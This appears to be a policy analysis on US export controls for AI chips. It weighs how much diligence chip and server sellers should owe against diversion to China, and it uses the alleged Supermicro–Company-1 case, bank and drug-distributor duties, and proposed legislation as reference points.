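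Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might not last. The AI Overwatch Act would partly address this concern by limiting what the administration can license.

### The proposed duties compared

| Bill | New duty | Who bears it | Trigger | Penalty |
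|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (June text) | Secure chips with an approved check; report failed checks if Commerce requires it | Commerce would decide; foundries that only manufacture are exempt | Export, re-export or transfer abroad | Existing export penalties |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; other licences wait for Congress | Commerce and chip sellers | A proposed sale to a country of concern | Existing export penalties, if Commerce enforces it through licensing |
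| MATCH Act | Get US permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China; limits on sales | Equipment makers | Sale or servicing | Existing export penalties, if Commerce enforces it through licensing |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | No new checks; rewards for informants | BIS pays the rewards | A tip that leads to a fine | Existing fines on the violator |
| Moolenaar–Gottheimer bill | Verify certain foreign users | US cloud companies | Use of US data centres to train AI models | Unclear |
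| Foster's planned bill | Hold a licence to run advanced chips | Probably the chips' operators | Connecting a chip | No bill introduced yet |

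## What standard of diligence could reasonably be required

The Chip Security Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide who must check on AI chips after a sale, and how thoroughly. That decision depends on how much care it is fair to expect of an exporter at all. Five standards cover most of the possibilities, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Actual knowledge: do not sell when you know that the buyer will divert the chips.
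2. Should have known: do not sell when a sensible company would have realised that.
3. Investigation: look into large or risky buyers before you sell to them.
4. Continued checking: keep verifying after the sale, and report anomalies to BIS.
5. Full liability: pay for any diversion, however careful you were.

US law is a mixture of these, since some violations require knowledge and others require no fault at all.

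The case for a stricter standard than actual knowledge depends on four premises: diversion is foreseeable, the exporter can discover it at lower cost than the state can, the burden is proportionate to the harm, and the duty does not simply move sales to less careful sellers. Each premise is true of some sellers and orders and false of others, which is a good reason not to apply one standard to everybody.

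### Actual knowledge and foreseeable diversion

Hardly anyone disputes that a company should not supply a buyer it knows is a smuggler. Those who think its duty ends there argue that a company without such knowledge has done nothing wrong, and that catching smugglers is the government's job.

A seller largely controls what it knows. US law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that rule does not cover a company that never set up any checks.

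A should-have-known standard would hold an exporter responsible for diversion it did not know about but should have. Supporters argue that diversion is foreseeable, that a competent seller would notice the signs, and that a seller who lacks that competence should be held responsible for the result, much as a careless driver is.

There is good evidence that diversion was foreseeable. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) warned that smuggling "should not come as a surprise" before most of the alleged schemes began. Supermicro had also faced a similar case itself. In 2006, BIS charged the company over servers and parts that went to Iran through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003, according to Fortune (2026). In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Malaysia's recorded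 imports of these chips had risen by more than 3,000% in a year, and wrote that "none of this was secret."

A seller may be able to foresee that some buyers will be smugglers without knowing which ones. If one in ten new cloud companies were a front for smuggling, a seller that refused them all would turn away nine honest customers for each smuggler. Being able to foresee some smuggling therefore justifies questioning every new buyer but refusing only those who give poor answers.

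Exporters also have reason to fear being judged in hindsight. Once prosecutors have described a scheme, every odd fact about the buyer looks like a warning, and a court may forget how many honest buyers look the same. In other negligence cases, courts deal with this by asking what the defendant could have seen at the time, and dated emails and order files make that easier to establish. But courts can't tell a compliance officer reviewing a $60 million order which checks will be enough. A should-have-known standard is fair, but it needs something more specific alongside it.

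### Investigation before the sale

The argument for requiring sellers to investigate depends on their being able to find out the truth more easily than BIS can. This is usually true of the buyer's premises. The buyer wants the servers, so the seller can demand to see the lease and power contract and to tour the site, while BIS needs the buyer's consent to inspect it, and often the host government's. The seller's engineers also know what a working installation requires.

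The government is usually better placed than sellers to trace money and ownership, because BIS can use subpoenas and intelligence reports. CNAS recommended in 2025 that the government share its leads with the industry. A sensible standard would require sellers to establish where the machines will run and check publicly available company records, while leaving hidden ownership mainly to the state.

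Whether the burden is proportionate depends on the size of the order. Suppose an investigation with a site visit costs $50,000. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of a $60 million order, but a fifth of the price of a single $250,000 server. Requiring sellers to visit every buyer would drive small resellers out of the market, while requiring visits only above a certain order size would encourage smugglers to split their orders. BIS could reduce the splitting by having sellers add up a buyer's purchases over a year, including those by companies with the same owner or address. A smuggler who uses unrelated shell companies and several resellers would still get chips through, but in small lots and at greater expense.

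When only some sellers are careful, buyers can turn to the others. After Seagate's two competitors stopped supplying Huawei, Seagate took all of the business. Rejected buyers may also try again under another name, as those in the Thai case did after the server maker stopped their first order. This problem should be easier to limit with AI chips, because most of them come from Nvidia. If Nvidia refused to supply server makers and distributors that skipped the checks, a rejected buyer would find few careless sellers outside the second-hand market.

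The Supermicro case suggests that investigating a buyer is not always enough to prevent diversion. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) recounts the events described in the indictment. Company-1, the alleged pass-through buyer, brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024. The rapid increase led Supermicro to audit the buyer and pause shipments that October. It briefly paused them again in April 2025. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers then went to China between late April and mid-May. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment's allegation that the accused arranged a "friendly" auditor and worked to remove the holds.

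If those allegations are true, a duty to investigate would have added little unless it specified what to investigate and whom to ask. The most useful facts are physical ones that someone other than the buyer can confirm, and for AI servers one of the best is electricity.

### Would the power supply have exposed Company-1?

An AI server is worth buying only if the buyer has somewhere to run it, so a seller can estimate how much power a customer's servers will need and compare that with the power capacity the customer has rented.

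The $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1 contained H100, H200 and B200 chips. The exact mix is not public, so the table works out the power as if each type had made up the whole amount:

power needed = total spending ÷ price per server × power per server

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at no more than 10.2 kilowatts and the B200 version at about 14.3 kilowatts. An H100 server needs about as much power as the H200 server. Prices vary much more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put an H100 server at about $190,000 for a very large buyer, while Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* found sellers asking about $324,000. For the newer models, the table uses the top of the H200 range and the bottom of the B200 range from IntuitionLabs' compilation of price guides.

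| Server type | Price | Number for $2.5 billion | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, large buyer's price | $190,000 | 13,200 | 134 MW |
| H100, asking price | $324,000 | 7,700 | 79 MW |
| H200 | $420,000 | 5,950 | 61 MW |
| B200 | $400,000 | 6,250 | 89 MW |

At maximum load, the servers would need between 60 and 135 megawatts (MW), before cooling. Servers seldom run at their maximum, but even at two-thirds of it, these would need 40 to 90 MW.

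In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that unnamed sources had identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of anything at that time. The sources also said that some of the servers went to Alibaba, which denies any involvement and any use of banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

OBON had announced its plans publicly. A press release from the data-centre operator OneAsia (2024) described several "4K" clusters of H100s at its site in northern Bangkok, at an estimated cost of more than $300 million. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) calls the contract "multi-megawatt" without giving a figure. But the whole site has only 20 MW for computing equipment, according to Data Center Map's *OneAsia North Bangkok Data Center*. If OBON had rented every rack, it could have run about $370 million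 to $820 million worth of servers. The purchases attributed to Company-1 would have needed three to seven such buildings.

The comparison would not have exposed the buyer at the start. If a 4K cluster means about 4,000 chips, it needs 500 servers and about 5 MW, and costs roughly $95 million to $160 million. The purchases of nearly $100 million in spring 2024 fitted the announced project quite well. A year later, a running total would have looked very different. The $510 million batch alone needed 12 to 27 MW, so it could have filled most or all of the building in a few weeks, leaving little or no capacity for the earlier servers.

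According to Nonproarchive, the indictment alleges that one of the accused helped to produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity. A seller that only collected documents would have accepted them. A useful check would have required the seller to phone the landlord, on a number it had found for itself, and ask how many megawatts the customer had and from what date.

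An exporter would have had few data-centre landlords in Bangkok to call. DC Byte's *泰国数据中心热潮*, an undated report on Thailand's data-centre boom, puts the city's capacity in operation at about 120 MW. DC Byte's *Bangkok’s Rise as Southeast Asia’s Next Data Centre Hub* (2025) gives more than 2,500 MW, but a substantial part of that capacity was still at an early stage. Even a 100 MW campus near Bangkok needed an $880 million loan, the largest ever for a Thai data centre, according to Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026). A little-known firm with a lease on that scale would have been easy to look up.

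One person told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several companies supplying servers to Siam AI, a Thai cloud company with its own sites, so OBON may not have needed power for the machines it resold. In that case, OBON was a distributor of those machines, not their end user, and the seller should have asked Siam AI to confirm the deliveries. OBON might also have been buying servers before its halls were built, but then the seller could have delivered them in stages as each hall got power.

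The check has limits. Earthmade's 27 servers needed less than half a megawatt, which almost any data centre could supply. Megaspeed had real data centres, so a seller would have needed accurate figures for each of them. The calculation also cannot catch a customer who installs the machines and sells them a year later. But it suits very large orders, where a few hours of work and a telephone call would be a trivial burden.

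### What banks do, and why chips are harder

Banks have long had a duty to investigate customers. In the United States, a bank generally has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer and at least one person who controls it. It also has to understand what the account is for, watch the transactions, and report suspicious ones to the Treasury without telling the customer.

Exporters could keep risk profiles of their customers, as banks do. A bank that knows a customer runs a restaurant will question a $10 million transfer. In the same way, a server maker that knows a customer has 5 MW of power should question an order that needs 20 MW. US law also lets banks share suspicions of money laundering with one another and gives them legal protection when they do. A similar arrangement for chip sellers would help with buyers who try another seller after being refused. At present,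 a server maker might hesitate to warn its competitors for fear of a defamation or antitrust suit.

The comparison with banks fails once the goods have left, because a bank still holds the customer's account and can see the next payment, while a server maker may see nothing after delivery. Banks are also no better than exporters at finding a hidden owner. They can usually rely on a customer's own statement of who owns the company unless they have reason to doubt it. James Tan owned all of Megaspeed on paper, so a seller following the banking rules would have arrived at his name, which was already in the company register.

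### Continued checking and the drug distributors' duty to report

The case for checking after the sale is that most diversion happens then. A buyer with honest plans may change them later, and a dishonest buyer can hide its intentions until delivery. C4ADS therefore calls for companies to treat compliance as "an ongoing obligation".

Some of this checking is cheap enough to be proportionate. CNAS calculated in 2023 that if 10,000 of a million exported chips had gone missing, inspectors who checked about 460 randomly chosen chips a year would have a 90% chance of noticing within six months. It estimated that such a programme would cost about $11 million a year. The calculation assumes that BIS has a register of chips to sample from, and that a chip counts as missing if its owner cannot produce it.

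The duty also includes reporting, with which American drug distributors have decades of experience. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Pillard (2017) explained that a distributor of controlled drugs must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, including those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The distributor must then either refuse the order or investigate it, and may ship only if the investigation shows that diversion is unlikely. It need not report an order if it clears up the suspicion first.

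Masters Pharmaceutical had a computer program that held any order above a pharmacy's highest monthly total in the previous six months. Staff were supposed to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation for the order and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed. Instead they deleted some orders, reduced others to a normal size, and shipped many without a call. One pharmacy said it needed so much oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters recorded their names. Staff sometimes noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but did not tell the DEA. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and the court upheld the decision.

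The DEA held that a suspicion needs far less evidence than a finding that diversion is likely, and this reasoning would transfer well to chips. Company-1's sudden growth would have been enough to raise suspicion in 2024, and Supermicro evidently noticed it, since it paused shipments that October. BIS did not ask Supermicro to stop supplying the buyer until August 2025. If Supermicro had been under a duty to report and had been unable to resolve its doubts, BIS could have acted ten months earlier. The electricity bill is a close equivalent to the list of dispensed drugs, because it shows whether the customer is using what it bought.

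Unlike the DEA, which registers every lawful pharmacy in the country and can inspect it, BIS has no register of foreign data centres and no right to enter them. Drug distributors can also learn what is normal from a pharmacy's monthly orders, whereas a data centre may place one huge order and then nothing for a year. A program like the one at Masters would therefore hold nearly every legitimate first purchase. Sellers of AI servers would do better to compare an order with the customer's power supply than with its past orders.

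Reporting also does little good if nobody reads the reports or they arrive late. US financial institutions file several million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because a bank rarely gets into trouble for filing too many. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control the Diversion of Opioids* found that the DEA often waited a full year for complete ordering data. BIS has fewer staff for the job, and some of its former officials allege that their superiors held back chip cases. But few companies buy AI servers by the hundred, so even a small agency could read a report on each doubtful buyer. A written report would also make it harder for the agency to claim later that nobody had warned it.

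### Full liability

Under the strictest standard, the exporter pays whenever its chips are diverted, and nobody has to prove what it knew. The economic argument for this standard is that the exporter profits from the sale and understands its own business better than a regulator does. If it has to pay for diversion, it will choose precautions that work and drop those that only make its records look good, so BIS would not need to write a checklist.

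This works only if the seller expects BIS to find the diversion. Take a $60 million order on which the seller makes $6 million, with a penalty of twice the order's value, or $120 million. If BIS discovers one diversion in four, a seller interested only in money would accept the order as long as it put the chance of diversion below 20%:

20% × 25% × $120 million = $6 million

If there were a one-in-five chance that a buyer was a smuggler, most people would want the seller to investigate further or refuse the sale. The penalty alone would not make a company that cautious, but a company that also feared for its reputation or export privileges would be more careful.

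Full liability also treats a careful company deceived by a criminal the same as a careless one. Supermicro (2026) describes itself as "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of three individuals, and says they deceived the federal authorities as well as its own compliance team. If government inspectors can't recognise a dummy server, it seems harsh to fine a company for the same mistake. Supermicro somewhat overstates how far the authorities were deceived, though. BIS had asked for a hold on shipments four months before the government inspection of December 2025, so it was already suspicious.

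Full liability would also undermine the duty to report, because a company that discovered a diversion would incriminate itself by reporting it. Full liability would favor sellers with few assets as well. A large server maker can pay a $120 million fine, while a reseller with two employees and a rented office will close, and its owner can open another company the next month. Sales might then shift to the firms that BIS has the most trouble punishing.

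Supporters of full liability can answer that BIS could reduce the penalty for companies that took care or came forward, and require small resellers to post a bond. Those changes would help, but they bring back the question of how much care is enough, which full liability was meant to avoid. A milder version, in which a seller deceived by its customer gives up only its profit on the diverted chips, is easier to defend. The seller would have no financial reason to hope that a doubtful order was genuine, and it would not face ruin for an honest mistake.

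### Dividing the work along the supply chain

The European Union has tried to extend its exporters' responsibility beyond the first buyer. Since March 2024, EU companies selling certain sensitive goods to most non-EU countries have had to include a contract clause forbidding re-export to Russia. The contract must provide remedies for a breach, and the seller must report any breach it learns of to its national authority. Since June 2024, EU companies must also use their "best efforts" to ensure that foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the sanctions on Russia.

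A no-re-export clause for chips would cost almost nothing and would give the seller a clear right to cancel later deliveries. CNAS suggested a similar contractual duty in 2023, which would require end users to get a licence before reselling. But the clause is only a promise by the buyer, and the smugglers in the criminal cases allegedly made such promises freely. The EU's version of the clause also exempts sales to partner countries, including Japan, and eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case allegedly passed through Japan.

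The best-efforts duty has a different gap, because it covers only companies that the exporter owns or controls. It would cover Cadence's Shanghai office, whose staff hid the customer's identity, but not Company-1, which nobody has described as a Supermicro subsidiary. The EU limits the duty to what is feasible given a company's size and degree of control, and that idea is worth borrowing. In the chip trade, it would mean requiring each company to do the checks that its position makes easy.

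| Company | What it can see | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Serial numbers, total supply, its own partners | Supply only sellers that check their buyers; vet the largest projects itself | Keep a record of where chips belong; run location signals; pass on warnings |
| Server maker | Order size, delivery address, often the installation | Confirm the site and its power with the landlord | Visit at short notice and switch machines on; report unexplained gaps |
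| Distributor | The next buyer | Name that buyer to the server maker's compliance staff | Report resales and changed delivery addresses |
| Cloud company | Its own machines and its tenants | Show who owns it, who is paying and where the servers will run | Check tenants; report any move or sale of the servers |

Nvidia is far from the end user and cannot inspect every server room, but its place at the top of the supply chain lets it make checks a condition of supply, as CNAS recommended in 2025 for chip companies and their distributors. Banks and Warren argued in their letter that Nvidia's diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". That is right if it means that Nvidia must find out whether its distributors really do the checks, but requiring Nvidia to repeat every check itself would be wasteful.

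A diligence standard is hardest to apply to distributors, since they keep their customers' names confidential. An independent auditor could hold the names and release them only when a chip goes missing. For sales from stock, the chips would stay in the warehouse until the distributor found a buyer and sent the auditor the name.

The person who approves a sale matters as much as the company. CNAS proposed in 2023 that staff in the United States should approve large exports. That might have helped in the Taiwanese case, where prosecutors accuse a local Nvidia manager, but not in the New York case, where one of the accused was a co-founder who lived in California. The approver's independence from the sales staff would matter more than their location.

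### A safe harbour for careful exporters

A safe harbour rule protects a company from penalties if it has met a defined standard. Under such a rule, a chip seller that had completed a list of checks and reported its doubts would pay no fine if the buyer turned out to be a smuggler.

The prescription drug trade shows why companies want a clear standard. Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call* complains that in nearly 50 years the DEA gave distributors little guidance on what makes an order suspicious, beyond the few words of the rule. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, reports that the industry was still asking for clarification after the Masters judgment. Hull was one of Masters' lawyers and Analysis Group is a consultancy, so neither is a neutral observer, but the complaint is reasonable. A company that can't tell how much checking is enough may check too little or refuse every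 unfamiliar customer.

The nearest proposal for chips is the licence that CNAS suggested in 2023 for high-volume exports. BIS would presume approval, and in return the exporter would have to carry out specified checks, such as visiting the end user. BIS could review each end user once and then allow unlimited shipments. Allowing unlimited shipments after one review now looks unwise, because Company-1's purchases were plausible only at first.

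Smugglers can also use any published list to learn what to prepare. If the list requires a lease, they will forge a lease, as someone allegedly did for Company-1. BIS could make this harder by defining each check by what it must establish. "Confirm with the landlord that the site has enough power for everything you have sold this customer" is much harder to satisfy with a forgery than "obtain a copy of the lease". Random visits would help for the same reason.

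The rule would also have to cover cases involving insiders. A company could lose the protection through a fraud against itself if a salesman's knowledge of the diversion were enough to remove it, but would have little reason to watch its sales staff if their knowledge made no difference. A fair compromise might keep the protection where a junior employee had deceived an independent compliance team, and withdraw it where a senior manager was involved or the company had ignored the team's warnings. On the allegations in the New York case, Supermicro would not qualify, because Yih-Shyan Liaw sat on its board.

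The server maker in the Thai case would not need protection, because it stopped the order. Protection would help companies that check properly and are still deceived by a skilled liar. It would help them most on sales to countries such as Japan, where no official has to approve the order. Under the November 2026 rule, many orders for Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore already go to BIS for approval. A licence gives the seller some of the same reassurance, provided that everything in the application was true.

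With such protection in place, it would be reasonable to require investigation before large or unusual sales, as well as short-notice visits and a duty to report unresolved doubts. A company search and a written declaration should normally be enough for a reseller that sells one server to a local university.

### Nvidia's view, and the case against the controls

Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". The cases support him. Nvidia cannot subpoena a bank in Hong Kong or arrest a broker in Kuala Lumpur, and a customer can always resell its chips a year later. Huang offered to share information with the government and said industry and government had to work together.

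Even if a company cannot stop chip smuggling alone, it should still do its share. Banks have to know their customers, although no bank can stop money laundering alone. Huang's argument is a good one against full liability, which would make the seller pay for failures that only a government could have prevented. It is a much weaker argument against requiring simple checks, such as telephoning a landlord. It also supports a duty on government, which should promptly tell companies about its own suspicions if it expects them to report suspicious buyers.

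A more radical objection is that the export controls are themselves a mistake. Huang called them a failure in May 2025. Critics point to lost sales and the boost to Huawei, and argue that the controls are evaded so often that China gets many of the chips anyway. In his Senate statement, Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. If so, extra paperwork works against that goal by giving buyers in cities such as Jakarta or Bangkok another reason to buy from non-American suppliers.

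The leaks are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Chinese buyers pay brokers a premium and accept chips without a warranty, which suggests they can't easily get equivalent chips at home. Leaks may equally be a reason to enforce the controls better. The effect on Huawei is harder to dismiss, because it would take years to appear and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done without the controls.

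Critics of the controls can still accept a duty not to help smugglers, since a company can obey a law while arguing for its repeal. Huang told the senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. Critics' objections matter more in deciding how heavy the duty should be. Someone who thinks a diverted H200 does little harm could reasonably accept the cheap checks and reject continuous monitoring. The government weakened its case for heavy duties on the H200 when it approved hundreds of thousands of comparable chips for sale to China. It has made no such exception for the B200, so a stricter duty is easier to justify for Blackwell chips than for the older ones.
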